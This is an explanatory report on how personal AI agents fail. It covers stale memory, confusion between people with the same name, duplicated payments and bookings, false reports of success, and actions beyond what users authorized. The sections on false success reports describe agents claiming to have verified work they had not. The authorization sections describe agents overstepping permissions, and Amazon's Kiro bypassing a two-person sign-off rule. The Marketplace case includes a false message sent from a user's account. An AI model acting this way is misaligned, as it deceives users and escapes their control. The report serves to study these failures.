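Even when a user announces a change, the old note has to go. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, looked at what a memory system passes to the model before it answers. A typical case was a meeting that had moved from 9:30 to 10:45. When the system simply stored each new fact, 70.3% of the contexts it prepared contained an outdated value, usually next to the current one. (The researchers had revised four-fifths of the facts, which is more than most lives would require.)

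When every fact had a correct label, such as "time of the meeting with Alex", and each new value replaced the old one under the same label, the system returned no outdated values. But it is hard to label facts correctly. A system may keep both the old and new values because it fails to match them, or discard a fact that is still true because it mistakes another fact for an update. When a fifth of updates were wrongly matched, the current value was missing for 22.5% of requests. In a set of more open-ended conversations without ready-made labels, the models linked at most 6% of updates to the facts they replaced.

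Keeping everything in memory doesn't solve the problem either. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that, once earlier facts had reversed, systems that added notes but never changed or removed them did worse than systems with no memory.

### Two people with one name

In Deng and Sinchaisri's test, once the outdated values were gone, all the remaining errors involved people who shared a first name. The memory system often ranked the right Alex's meeting first but also returned another Alex's. Knowing who the user is talking to helps identify the right person, but not when the request is about someone else.

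Family words cause the same problem. *Time and Space* (2026), a design for the memory of personal agents, gives the example of a user who calls both their mother and their mother-in-law "mom". If the software links the word to one of them the first time it appears, nothing later marks that link as a guess. The proposed system instead keeps both people as candidates until two pieces of evidence agree. A bank transfer labeled "mom living expenses" isn't enough, because it could be for either.

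The agent may also never learn that two people match the request. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as canceling Sophia Silva's flight reservation, where two reservations matched. They varied what the search tool returned and recorded how often the agent took the irreversible step without asking.

| What the search returned | 36 earlier models | Three newest models |
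|---|---|---|
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |
| One reservation and a total of two | 54% | 0% |
| One, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |

The newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, looked up the second reservation whenever the tool gave a total count. When nothing indicated that a second reservation existed, they canceled the one they saw, as almost anyone would. In that case the connector is at fault, and a better model won't fix the problem.

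Zhao and colleagues next added a second customer with the same name and zip code to a simulated online shop. When the search returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier models changed that person's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. When the search returned both customers, agents made fewer of these errors but often revealed one customer's details to the other. The best solution was a search that asked for the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched. This ruled out changes to the wrong account, provided the customer gave the right street, and agents completed as many tasks as they did without the second customer.

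Ana's agent could use a similar check. If she has two Bens in her contacts, the right one is probably the one whose chat mentions Thursday's dinner. Agents can also learn worse rules. In an example from *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), an agent writes itself a guideline for names that match several contacts. The guideline is to pick the best match, for instance the most recent contact, and ask the user only if the choice is still ambiguous. The most recent Ben could easily be someone who has nothing to do with the dinner.

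### Details that were never the user's

An agent's messages can include personal details that don't match anything in the user's life. In internal posts that Reuters reviewed, Meta employees reported that Muse had written to them about a childcare request they hadn't made, career advice they hadn't asked for and orders they hadn't placed. One employee used Muse for weather and tide information for fishing. In November 2026, Paul reported, Muse added two bank balances to its usual message, $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. The employee wrote that he had never shared a bank account with Muse or discussed banking with it, and feared that the balances were someone else's.

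Meta said that the model had generated many of these messages, but others may have had a different cause. Reuters could not establish whether any real data had leaked. An invented balance mainly harms a user who relies on it, while a real one would mean that Muse had mixed up two people's accounts and might be showing the employee's data to a stranger.

The recipient can't tell which has happened, since an invented balance looks just like a real one. Meta has a better chance of finding out, because it can check what was in the agent's context when the agent wrote each message. The fisherman noticed the balances because he had never connected a bank account to Muse, and he might have believed them if he had.

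## Actions that fail, repeat or are wrongly reported as done

An agent can safely reopen an email it misread or repeat a calendar search that got no reply. Changing something in another company's system is harder, because the agent may never learn whether the change happened. If a payment request gets no reply, repeating it may charge the card twice, and giving up may leave the bill unpaid.

### When a confirmation goes missing

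Suppose the restaurant requires a $50 deposit for Ana's table on Saturday. Her agent sends the payment request, and the restaurant's payment service charges her card and sends back a confirmation. The connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so after 30 seconds the harness reports a timeout to the model. The model treats this as a failure and pays again. This time the confirmation arrives, and the agent tells Ana that it has paid the deposit, although her card has been charged twice, for a total of $100.

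The agent can't tell what went wrong from the error alone, because the same timeout can follow very different events.

| What happened | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The request never reached the payment service | Pay again |
| The service charged the card, but its reply got lost | Not pay again |
| The service is still working and will charge the card in a minute | Wait |

Sometimes an action repeats without producing an error. A network can deliver one payment request twice, and the service then charges the card twice while the agent receives an ordinary success message.

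Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how agents cope with such faults by making selected requests fail in specific ways across six simulated services, including billing, email and social media. Nine models made 25,930 attempts in total, and software compared each attempt with a complete record of what the services had done. Most instructions ended by asking for every action to happen exactly once. The table shows how often agents duplicated an action after four of the faults.

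| Fault | Six stronger models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Action done, confirmation lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| Action done, service reports an error | 8% | 47% |
| Request delayed, carried out after the timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 75% |

Li left the ninth model, GPT-4.1, out of the combined figures because it finished only part of the test. Agents made no duplicates when nothing went wrong. Because Li caused the faults on purpose, these rates show what agents do after a fault but don't measure how often real payments go wrong.

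The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the attempts that produced a duplicate, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. A report like that would have given Ana no reason to check her card statement.

### Request keys

Long before agents existed, payment companies handled lost confirmations with idempotency keys, unique strings that the sending software attaches to requests. The service stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result instead of charging the card again. An agent can therefore retry with the same key until it gets an answer, whichever of the events in the first table occurred.

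The key has to stay the same for every retry and change for every new action. It can be calculated from the contents of the request. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, does this and remembers each key for 24 hours by default. Under such a rule, if Ana sends Ben $20 for a taxi in the morning and another $20 in the evening, the second payment could look like a retry and never go through. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) includes a time slot in the calculation, so the same payment gets a new key later on, but so does a retry that falls into the next slot. It is safer for the harness to create one random key for each action the model decides on and store it until the action succeeds.

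Few services accept keys for anything except payments. In Li's simulation, which copied common industry practice, only billing and one social platform did. When Li let every service accept keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%, because the models attached a key in 98% of attempts without being told to. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one. When the harness attached the keys, agents did everything exactly once in 99% of attempts.

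### Checking before trying again

If a service doesn't accept keys, the agent can check whether the first attempt worked before it retries. Ana's agent would look up recent charges, find the $50 one and stop. The stronger models in Li's test nearly always checked after a timeout, so they almost never duplicated an action whose confirmation was lost.

An agent that checks for a charge before retrying a payment can still pay twice if the first request is delayed. It finds no charge and pays again, and then the first payment goes through as well. Li proves that checking alone can't rule this out unless the agent knows the longest time a request can take. To guarantee that the bill gets paid, the agent must eventually retry if it finds no charge, because the first request may have been lost. But until a delayed request arrives, checks can't distinguish it from a lost one, and it may arrive after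 the retry.

Waiting before checking helps prevent duplicates when the delay is short and known. When every delay was exactly 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking avoided duplicates in 99% of attempts. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour avoided them in only 84%, and the average attempt took 50 minutes of simulated time, which few people would accept for a dinner deposit.

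Some records also update late. A sent-mail folder can take two minutes to show a new message, so an agent that checks too early may send it again. Among agents that checked after a lost confirmation, 13.4% created a duplicate when the records lagged, compared with 0.8% when they were up to date.

Agents made fewer duplicates when they had no way to check (13%) than when they had one (28% to 31%). Without a record to consult, the stronger models asked a human operator in 87% of cases, but they were falsely confident when a record existed but didn't yet show the action. So when Ana's agent is unsure whether a payment went through, it may do better to ask her to look at her banking app. Li's simulated operator always knew the truth, but Ana might not be able to tell, because a real banking app may show only a pending charge, or nothing yet.

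A harness can also make things worse by retrying on its own before the model has seen any error, a common default in ordinary software. In Li's test, this cut the share of attempts in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. When Li removed the sentence in the user's request that asked for each action to happen exactly once, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could have resolved, mostly because the weaker models stopped checking.

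### Undoing earlier steps

A task can also fail halfway, even with every confirmation in place. Suppose Ana's agent books a hotel for a weekend trip and then finds that the trains have sold out. Software can undo a group of changes within one database as if none of them had happened, but no such mechanism covers a hotel and a railway together. The agent therefore has to take a compensating action, a new action that offsets the earlier one, which here means cancelling the hotel booking.

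Compensation rarely undoes an action completely. The hotel may keep a fee, and a refund may take days. Li counted a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it, because the money had left the customer's account. The cancellation can also time out, which raises the original problem again.

When booking a trip, a careful agent checks for trains before it books the hotel, prefers a room it can cancel, and leaves the steps it can't reverse until last. It also needs to keep a list of what it has done, with booking numbers, where compaction can't shorten it, because the agent can't cancel a reservation it has forgotten.

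### What still works on a web page

An agent that clicks through a website loses the strongest of these remedies.

| Remedy | Through a connector | Through a web page |
|---|---|---|
| Request key | Available if the service accepts one | The agent normally can't add one |
| Reading back | The agent looks up the record | The agent opens the order history, confirmation emails or card transactions |
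| Compensating action | The agent calls a cancel or refund operation | The agent uses a cancel button or writes to customer service |

A shop's page may create its own key to detect when a customer clicks "Pay" twice. The agent cannot control this key, and restarting the checkout usually creates a new one, so the shop may not recognise a second payment as a repeat. Refreshing a page straight after a payment can also be risky, because the browser may send the form again. Opening the order history separately is a safer way to check whether the order went through.

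An agent can also easily mistake an unsaved choice for a final one. In many forms, a choice counts only after the user clicks "Save", "Apply" or "Confirm", but the page can look final before then. *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of how agents handle individual parts of web pages, therefore grades only the state that remains after that click.

The same agent may use either route. Muse fills in forms on ordinary shopping sites but exchanges structured data with sellers that use Shopify or Stripe, according to PPC Land. Stripe accepts request keys. Muse books some flights through Duffel, which connects directly to airlines' systems, and others on the airline's own site, according to PhocusWire. Two purchases that look alike to the user can therefore carry different risks, depending on what the seller's systems support.

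### The hotel that Muse booked twice

A journalist's hotel booking in September 2026 involved both a false report and a repeated action. The headline of The Information's *Meta's Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414* gives the amount at stake. The details below are provisional because they come from a French summary, Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), which AI agents wrote and the site published without human review.

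The journalist asked Muse for two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica and supplied card details through a process involving Chase and Stripe. Muse then displayed an error, saying that the transaction had failed and that it had not charged the card. The payment had in fact gone through. When the journalist showed Muse a screenshot of the charge, it produced a Marriott confirmation number. But it had made two reservations for the same stay, and the hotel's staff canceled one to spare the journalist another $408 plus taxes and fees. (The summary doesn't explain why the headline has a different figure.)

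A lost confirmation followed by a retry would explain all of this, but Le Fil IA doesn't give a cause. Muse might also have made the second reservation only after it saw the screenshot. Either way, an error during payment didn't prove that the card hadn't been charged. Muse could have said it didn't know whether the card had been charged, or checked for a reservation before answering. The customer found the charge, and hotel employees carried out the compensating action.

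### What users complain about

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, October 2026) presents MANDATE, the largest collection of such complaints, which classifies how agents depart from what users expect when they hand over a task. The researchers, from Georgia Tech and Microsoft, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums about AI agents. They worked out the categories from a small sample, used a model to look for missing ones, and then had a model label the whole collection. The labelling identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. The table shows all 23 categories in seven groups, with each category's share of the failures.

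| Group | Share | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress 15.4%; using excessive time or money 9.1%; stopping early 4.5% |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Ignoring an instruction 13.0%; departing from the agreed plan 11.5%; planning unwanted work 1.8%; not adapting to changes 0.5% |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | False accounts of actions taken 10.3%; of files or systems 3.2%; of its own tools 3.1%; of sources 0.8% |
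| Autonomy | 15.7% | Going beyond the task 7.5%; not asking before a serious step 4.2%; bypassing security 1.3%; asking needlessly 1.2%; leaving its role 0.8%; misusing sub-agents 0.6% |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Overconfidence 3.6%; giving in to the user against the evidence 1.4%; flattery or excessive apology 1.3%; overrating its own work 0.5% |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | One category |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | One category: passing a check without achieving its purpose |

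These are shares of complaints, so they can't show how often agents fail. The forums focus heavily on coding, and people are more likely to post about a failure that annoyed them. In a sample that people also labeled, the labeling model was nearly always right when it labeled something a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures.

Between January 2025 and June 2026, the adherence group's share of complaints fell from 31.4% to 20.7%, while termination and resources rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models got better at following instructions, so people gave them longer tasks with more opportunity to waste time. But the shares add up to 100%, so a fall in one group raises the others even if nothing else changes. The trend therefore doesn't show that any given task became more likely to end in a loop.

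The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users of agents, almost half of them software engineers. Each participant read scenarios for five of the categories, said whether they had experienced each kind of failure, and rated its severity and how easy it would be to notice on a scale from 1 to 5. Across the categories, failures rated more severe tended to be rated harder to notice (the correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61). Bypassing security had an average severity of 4.2, compared with 2.4 for stopping early. False accounts of actions were among the failures that participants considered both serious and hard to notice.

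Of the 17 participants who rated an agent running on without progress, 11 had experienced it. Of the 14 who rated an exposure of information, 1 had. These numbers are rough because so few people rated each category, but the ranking of the categories by experience had almost no relation to their ranking on Reddit. This is another reason not to read the Reddit shares as failure rates. Both sources probably undercount false reports of completion, because people don't complain about an action they still believe took place.

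### Deciding when a task is finished

After each step, an agent has to decide whether to stop. It can get this decision wrong by stopping too early, looping endlessly or falsely reporting success.

| | Task finished | Task unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stops | Correct | Early stop, plus a false report if the agent says it is done |
| Agent continues | Needless further actions | Correct if it is making progress, otherwise a loop |

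Completing a task and recognizing that it is done are separate abilities. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested models in simulated physical environments, where the agent had to reach a goal and then report success. One open model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal 399 times but failed to report it in 201 of those attempts, mostly because it kept moving around. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this mistake only four times. In other attempts, agents reported success after making no progress.

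Early stopping was the most common failure in MyPCBench, and the user can often fix it by telling the agent to continue. Agents can also get stuck in loops, where they keep trying without getting closer to the goal. If a click has no effect, the model sees almost the same screen again and may well choose the same click. One Reddit user in the MANDATE collection described an agent that apologized 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. A harness can end loops by limiting steps or detecting repeated actions, but a strict step limit will also cut off long tasks that are going well.

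Loops do more harm when each repetition affects other people. In late January 2026, Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set up OpenClaw to send him a news digest every morning. Boyd said that after he gave it access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also messaged random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Bloomberg that the software was "simply not done yet", according to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026).

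The story gives no cause. The agent may have been stuck in a loop, or it may have treated each message in the chat as a new request, including its own. Request keys wouldn't have helped if every message was a new action with a new key. A cap in the harness of, say, ten messages an hour would have limited the damage whatever the cause. (Writing to strangers also raises the question of what Boyd had allowed it to do.)

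### False reports of success

An agent that stops early leaves the user with a half-finished task, and if it reports success, the user may not find out until, for example, an expected refund fails to arrive. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed attempts by eight families of models on τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service. In 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 47% of those on retail tasks, the agent claimed in its last message that an action had happened when it hadn't.

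The figure was only 3% on telecom tasks. In those tasks, the simulated customer could operate the phone and see whether it worked, so they would quickly discover a false claim. Advani cautions that one such setting isn't enough to establish the cause.

Agents that wrongly report success often claim to have checked their work. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reviewed 45 tasks that the model Kimi K3 failed in a test of command-line work. In 35 of them the agent finished with a report, and each time it said it had verified all the requirements. In three cases the agent had noticed a discrepancy while checking and blamed it on something else, such as a fault in its own test.

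An agent may also do real work but claim to have achieved more than it did. Of the unfaithful claims that *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorted, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent reported "Done" after every step had succeeded, but it had uploaded its changes to the wrong copy of a project, so they never reached the request they were meant for.

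Training may contribute to false reports of success. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two training attempts in which the agent tried to deliver some audio clips and the tool rejected the request. The agent admitted the failure in one attempt but claimed in the other that it had delivered the clips. It completed the delivery later in both attempts and received the full reward each time, because the grading covered only the final result. This kind of training gives a model no reason to prefer the truthful message.

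### Independent checks of the end state

The most direct remedy is to accept an agent's report that a task is done only after something other than the agent has checked the result. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) found that agents wrongly reported completion in 21 of 56 test runs with working services. A rule that compared each report with the actual state at the time of the report would have caught all but one of these errors.

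Checking whether an agent succeeded requires looking at the result, because the agent's own account can be misleading. Advani gave five older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, transcripts of agents' attempts and asked whether the agent had succeeded. The models did little better than guessing, even with the full task specification, and tended to accept confident closing messages as true. By contrast, *RUIBench* (2026), a test in which coding agents control robots, showed a fresh model only the final camera images, and that model recognized 70% of one agent's false claims of success and 81% of another's. Both agents had already received the same images, but they usually claimed success without taking another look.

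*StateAct* (2026) adds such a check to an agent that operates a computer. When the agent tries to finish, a separate checker receives the user's request and access to the machine, but none of the agent's messages or plans. It can read files but not edit them. For a calendar task, it must find the entry in the calendar's stored data, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a file the agent created. If something is missing, the checker sends the agent back to fix it, up to three times.

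For Ana's dinner, a checker like this could open the restaurant's booking page, the calendar and the chat with Ben, and confirm that all three show Saturday at 8. It would have caught the hotel's second reservation only if it had also looked for extra bookings. It also can't check information it has no way to read, such as whether a shop has begun to process a refund.

An agent can also wrongly report success because it checks its work too early. *Incident-Arena* (2026) gave an agent a database fault that an outside process reintroduced about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 attempts, the agent reported the fault as resolved. Each time, it had tested its repair, and the test had succeeded in the brief moment before the fault came back. On the same task without the outside process, all 17 reports were correct. The same problem can arise more slowly in errands, such as when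 a hotel accepts a booking and cancels it an hour later because the card payment fails. To catch that, the agent would have to check again after telling Ana that the room was hers.

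## Actions the user did not authorize, and what approvals and permissions prevent

An agent can complete a task, report it truthfully and still have done something its user never allowed. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult a support forum. The agent posts a reply from the user's account, including sensitive code, and then reports the correct fix. Nothing stopped it, because the account that let it read the forum also let it post.

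What the agent can do, what the user has allowed and what the user wants are different things here.

| | Question | In the forum example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | What can the agent do? | Read the forum and post on it |
| Authorization | What has the user allowed? | Reading the forum |
| Intent | What does the user want? | A working program, without showing the code to strangers |

A service can enforce access because it accepts or rejects each call, but authorization often exists only as a sentence or two of ordinary language that the model has to interpret. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, stress that an agent may not be authorized to do everything its tools allow. Intent can be narrower than authorization. If the user had added "ask on the forum if you need to", the agent would have been authorized to post, but the user probably would not have wanted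 the post to include the code.

An action can be unauthorized even if it does no damage. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user asks which emails she could archive or delete, and the agent deletes a few promotional emails without asking her. She loses nothing important, but Zhang and colleagues still count this as a breach because she had kept the decision for herself. Some people would be glad to have the promotions gone, but she learns only afterward that the agent chose well.

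Even people who study AI agents sometimes find it unclear whether a user authorized an action. In one test, a performer asked an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some shows. The AI agent also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. A human reviewer considered the extra details unauthorized, while the model that graded the test classified them as part of the request.

### How often agents exceed their authorization

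Zhang and colleagues built the AuthorizationBench test from 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its user hadn't allowed. For each case, they specified the instruction, what would count as completing it, and one or more unauthorized actions. They varied the setting, stakes or circumstances to produce 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, shopping, finance and healthcare.

The agent could complete every task without the unauthorized action, but nothing blocked it from taking that action. It could also contact a simulated user, who answered questions and refused the unauthorized action if the agent proposed it. The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, which made 24 configurations. Running each configuration on 286 tasks gave 6,864 trajectories.

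Agents took an unauthorized action in 19.2% of cases. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best configuration, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6% for the worst, which used GLM 5.3.

| | No unauthorized action | Unauthorized action |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 5,118 | 1,209 |
| Task not completed | 431 | 106 |

Agents overstepped in 19% of the attempts that completed the task and in 20% of those that didn't. Across configurations, the correlation between completing tasks and overstepping was zero. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 each completed about 95% of tasks, but GLM 5.3 overstepped in 24% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 15%. This isn't surprising, because fixing a program and noticing that nobody has allowed a forum post are different abilities. However, nearly all the configurations completed more than 80% of tasks, so a relationship would be hard to detect.

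An agent can also go beyond what the user authorized and still fail the task. In one task, a user asked for a quarterly target figure from the agent's working folder. Gemini 3.8 Flash listed running processes, searched folders outside the one it was supposed to use, and read a private finance file before it ran out of steps.

More reasoning had mixed effects.

| Model | Unauthorized, low effort | Unauthorized, high effort |
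|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% |

The changes for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 were statistically significant but small, and they went in opposite directions. Extra reasoning may help a model notice a limit, but it may also help it think of more things to do or reasons a step is acceptable. A user therefore can't rely on a higher effort setting to keep an agent within its limits.

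### Ordinary pressures and planted instructions

Each task in AuthorizationBench contains something that might lead the agent to overstep. Most of these pressures are ordinary. The instruction may be vague about where to stop, or a standing setting may conflict with the user's latest request. An urgent-looking item may appear next to the assigned one. A forbidden shortcut may take fewer steps than the permitted route, or someone without authority may make an extra action sound reasonable. Other tasks contain planted text that tells the agent to take the unauthorized action or makes it seem approved.

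Zhang and colleagues compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the pressure was ordinary or malicious. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of attempts under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under malicious injection. All four models showed the same pattern. This may be because developers train models to distrust planted commands, while an ordinary situation contains nothing suspicious. The figures don't mean that attackers are less dangerous, because a real attacker can try many wordings and choose the most damaging action.

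In 91 other pairs, agents overstepped in 17.9% of attempts when the unauthorized action would directly harm someone's safety, privacy or property, and in 20.8% when it wouldn't. That difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Agents that asked the user something before finishing took unauthorized actions in 14.0% of attempts, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't ask. But asking may not be the cause, since an agent that asks may be more careful in other ways. The simulated user also replied at once and never approved anything unauthorized, which is true of few real users. In 68% of the attempts where an agent both overstepped and contacted the user, it made contact only after the first unauthorized action, too late to prevent it.

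The 19.2% is not a rate for everyday use, because Zhang and colleagues started from known failures and put a temptation in every task, whereas most errands contain none. In one respect the figure may be too low, because the grading covered only the unauthorized actions listed for each task. The tasks were also short, at no more than five minutes or 35 turns, and none of the models was from the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 generation.

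A single successful run is also weak evidence that the next one will succeed. The researchers ran each of 30 tasks three times with every configuration. In 24% of the task-configuration pairs, the agent took an unauthorized action in at least one of the three runs.

### What changes when the user states the limits

Coding agents overstep in similar ways and may delete unrelated files or rewrite settings the user never mentioned. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents harmless requests in two versions, one that stated what the agent was authorized to touch and one that didn't. The coding agent Claude Code never did anything extra when the request included this statement, but did so 17.1% of the time when it didn't. Omitting the statement raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points in the other models they compared.

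The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study of 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Rates of unauthorized actions were much lower with a harness that asked before continuing than with more permissive ones. In a follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), about one in five harmless coding tasks led to an unauthorized action. In one task, the agents only had to move a database to a new format, and all four agents tested exposed the live system's passwords.

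Qu and colleagues conclude that a test that states the limits shows whether an agent follows a written rule, not whether it can work out the limits itself. The result is more encouraging for users, since a sentence about what to leave alone seems to help a great deal. But that sentence has to stay in the agent's context after compaction, and the user has to think of it in the first place. Ana, asking her agent to move a dinner, might not think to add "don't tell Ben about the clinic".

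### The Marketplace pickup

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. He said he meant it as an experiment (Sataua, 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*). He gave Muse his building's address as the pickup location and chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, so Muse could reply without asking for his approval each time.

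Within a day, Muse had agreed on a price with a buyer, given him the address and arranged a pickup. When the buyer arrived late at night, it answered from Robb's account, "Yep, I'm here!" Robb wasn't there and didn't know anyone was coming. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies*, which cites messages that *The Guardian* reviewed. Robb learned of the visit from Muse afterward and told it not to agree to more pickups without checking with him.

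Meta and Robb disagree more about what he had allowed than about what happened. David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, first replied that in similar reports the company had consistently found that Muse followed instructions and asked for permission correctly. Sood (2026) pointed out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that, at that stage, neither this reply nor Robb's screenshots could establish whether Muse had exceeded its permissions in his case. After a review, Singleton said Meta had found "no breach of privacy controls".

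Robb reviewed the activity with Meta and learned that his standing permission covered a reply template containing the address. He had assumed that Muse would ask again before accepting an offer or arranging a visit. He thought he had only allowed it to answer questions about a keyboard, which he saw as a separate decision from inviting a stranger to his building.

Both accounts can be true. Meta's finding suggests that the software followed the setting, but not that a user would understand the setting to include a late-night visit. Robb also says that Meta intends to make the permission prompt clearer, so the old wording was probably not clear enough. The "Yep, I'm here!" message is a separate failure, whatever the setting covered, because permission to send messages does not include permission to send false ones.

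The buyer made the wasted trip but had no say in any of this. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 695 documented failures of deployed AI systems. When agents had acted with little human involvement, the harm sometimes reached people who, like the buyer, had never used them. An approval prompt protects such people only if the user considers their interests too.

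### How permission for one purpose spreads to others

Broad permission categories can let an agent do more than the user intended. Permission to "send messages" covers answering a question, revealing an address and making an appointment, and the software may treat all three as the same operation. Arntz (2026), in *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*, warns that an agent may take permission to reply as permission to share sensitive information or commit the user to a meeting.

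Permissions can also combine to allow actions the user did not authorize. Ana's agent needs access to her calendar to find a free evening and to her chat app to write to Ben. Each permission makes sense by itself, but together they let the agent tell Ben about her clinic appointment. Zhou and Zhang argue that reading a document and passing it on need separate authorization. The same applies when an agent sends a document to an outside service for processing, because the service then receives the contents.

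Agents can inherit more access than their task requires. In 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro received the job of fixing a bug and took over the elevated access of the engineer it was working for. Wang and colleagues report that it bypassed a rule requiring two people to sign off on changes to live systems and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The engineer's access was wide because an engineer needs it for many jobs, but the agent had only one. (An agent that hands part of a task to another agent can pass on its access in the same way.)

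Permission can also outlast the situation in which the user gave it. An "always allow" choice made for one sale still applies to the next, even if the user would never let the new buyer into the building. An agent may also queue a message and send it after the user has withdrawn approval or the recipient's contact details have changed. Zhou and Zhang therefore argue for checking permission both when the agent prepares an action and when the action takes effect.

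Withdrawing permission doesn't erase the data an agent has already seen. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that an agent with access to a credit card account can read the entire transaction history within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" that data. A user who connects the account to pay one bill may expose years of purchase records. Similarly, turning off memory sharing between ChatGPT and a dot doesn't automatically delete what the dot has already received.

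### An experiment with rules that users write

Robb had a crude choice between approving every message and allowing all of them. Many designers hope people will do better if they can set rules in advance for different kinds of action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August 2026 with 113 American adults who didn't work in the software industry.

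Each participant supervised an agent through the same simulated day, which included sorting email, getting to the airport and preparing for a trip. The agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were needed to do what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the request, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or posting publicly about the trip.

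Yan compared three ways of deciding whether an action could run. One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Actions with none of these consequences ran automatically.

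| | Approve every action | Automated review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excessive actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest excessive actions, mainly because they postponed most of the decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 themselves, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

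The automated reviewer caught all seven excessive actions in that group and referred them to the participants, who approved nearly half of them even after seeing each one described in plain language.

The reason people with their own rules approved a larger share is less clear. Those who felt strongly could choose "never", which removed their refusals from the prompts and partly explains the difference. But even counting automatic outcomes, 60% of the excessive actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action. Writing rules may have made participants feel they had already protected themselves, though Yan's data can't show this. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control.

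Choosing "never" instead of "ask" for private data would have blocked both excessive actions without blocking any necessary ones, because none of those required private data. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". However, participants didn't know in advance what would come up that day, and an agent that can never read private information would be little use with a bank statement.

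An "excessive" action also isn't always unwanted. Almost everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and a user who knowingly approves an action has authorized it. Without that call, the approval rates fall to 32% for people who decided on everything and 61% for those with their own rules, so the call doesn't explain the difference between the two groups. Before the simulation, participants had said they would never want some of the excessive actions. When 56 of these later reached them as prompts, they approved 24. They may have changed their minds once they saw a specific case, or they may have approved without much thought.

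No one's money or messages were at risk, and people may be stricter when their own are. After correction for multiple comparisons, the user's rules differed reliably from approving every action but not from automated review. Yan recruited some participants for the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the first batch alone gave a similar result.

### Approval fatigue

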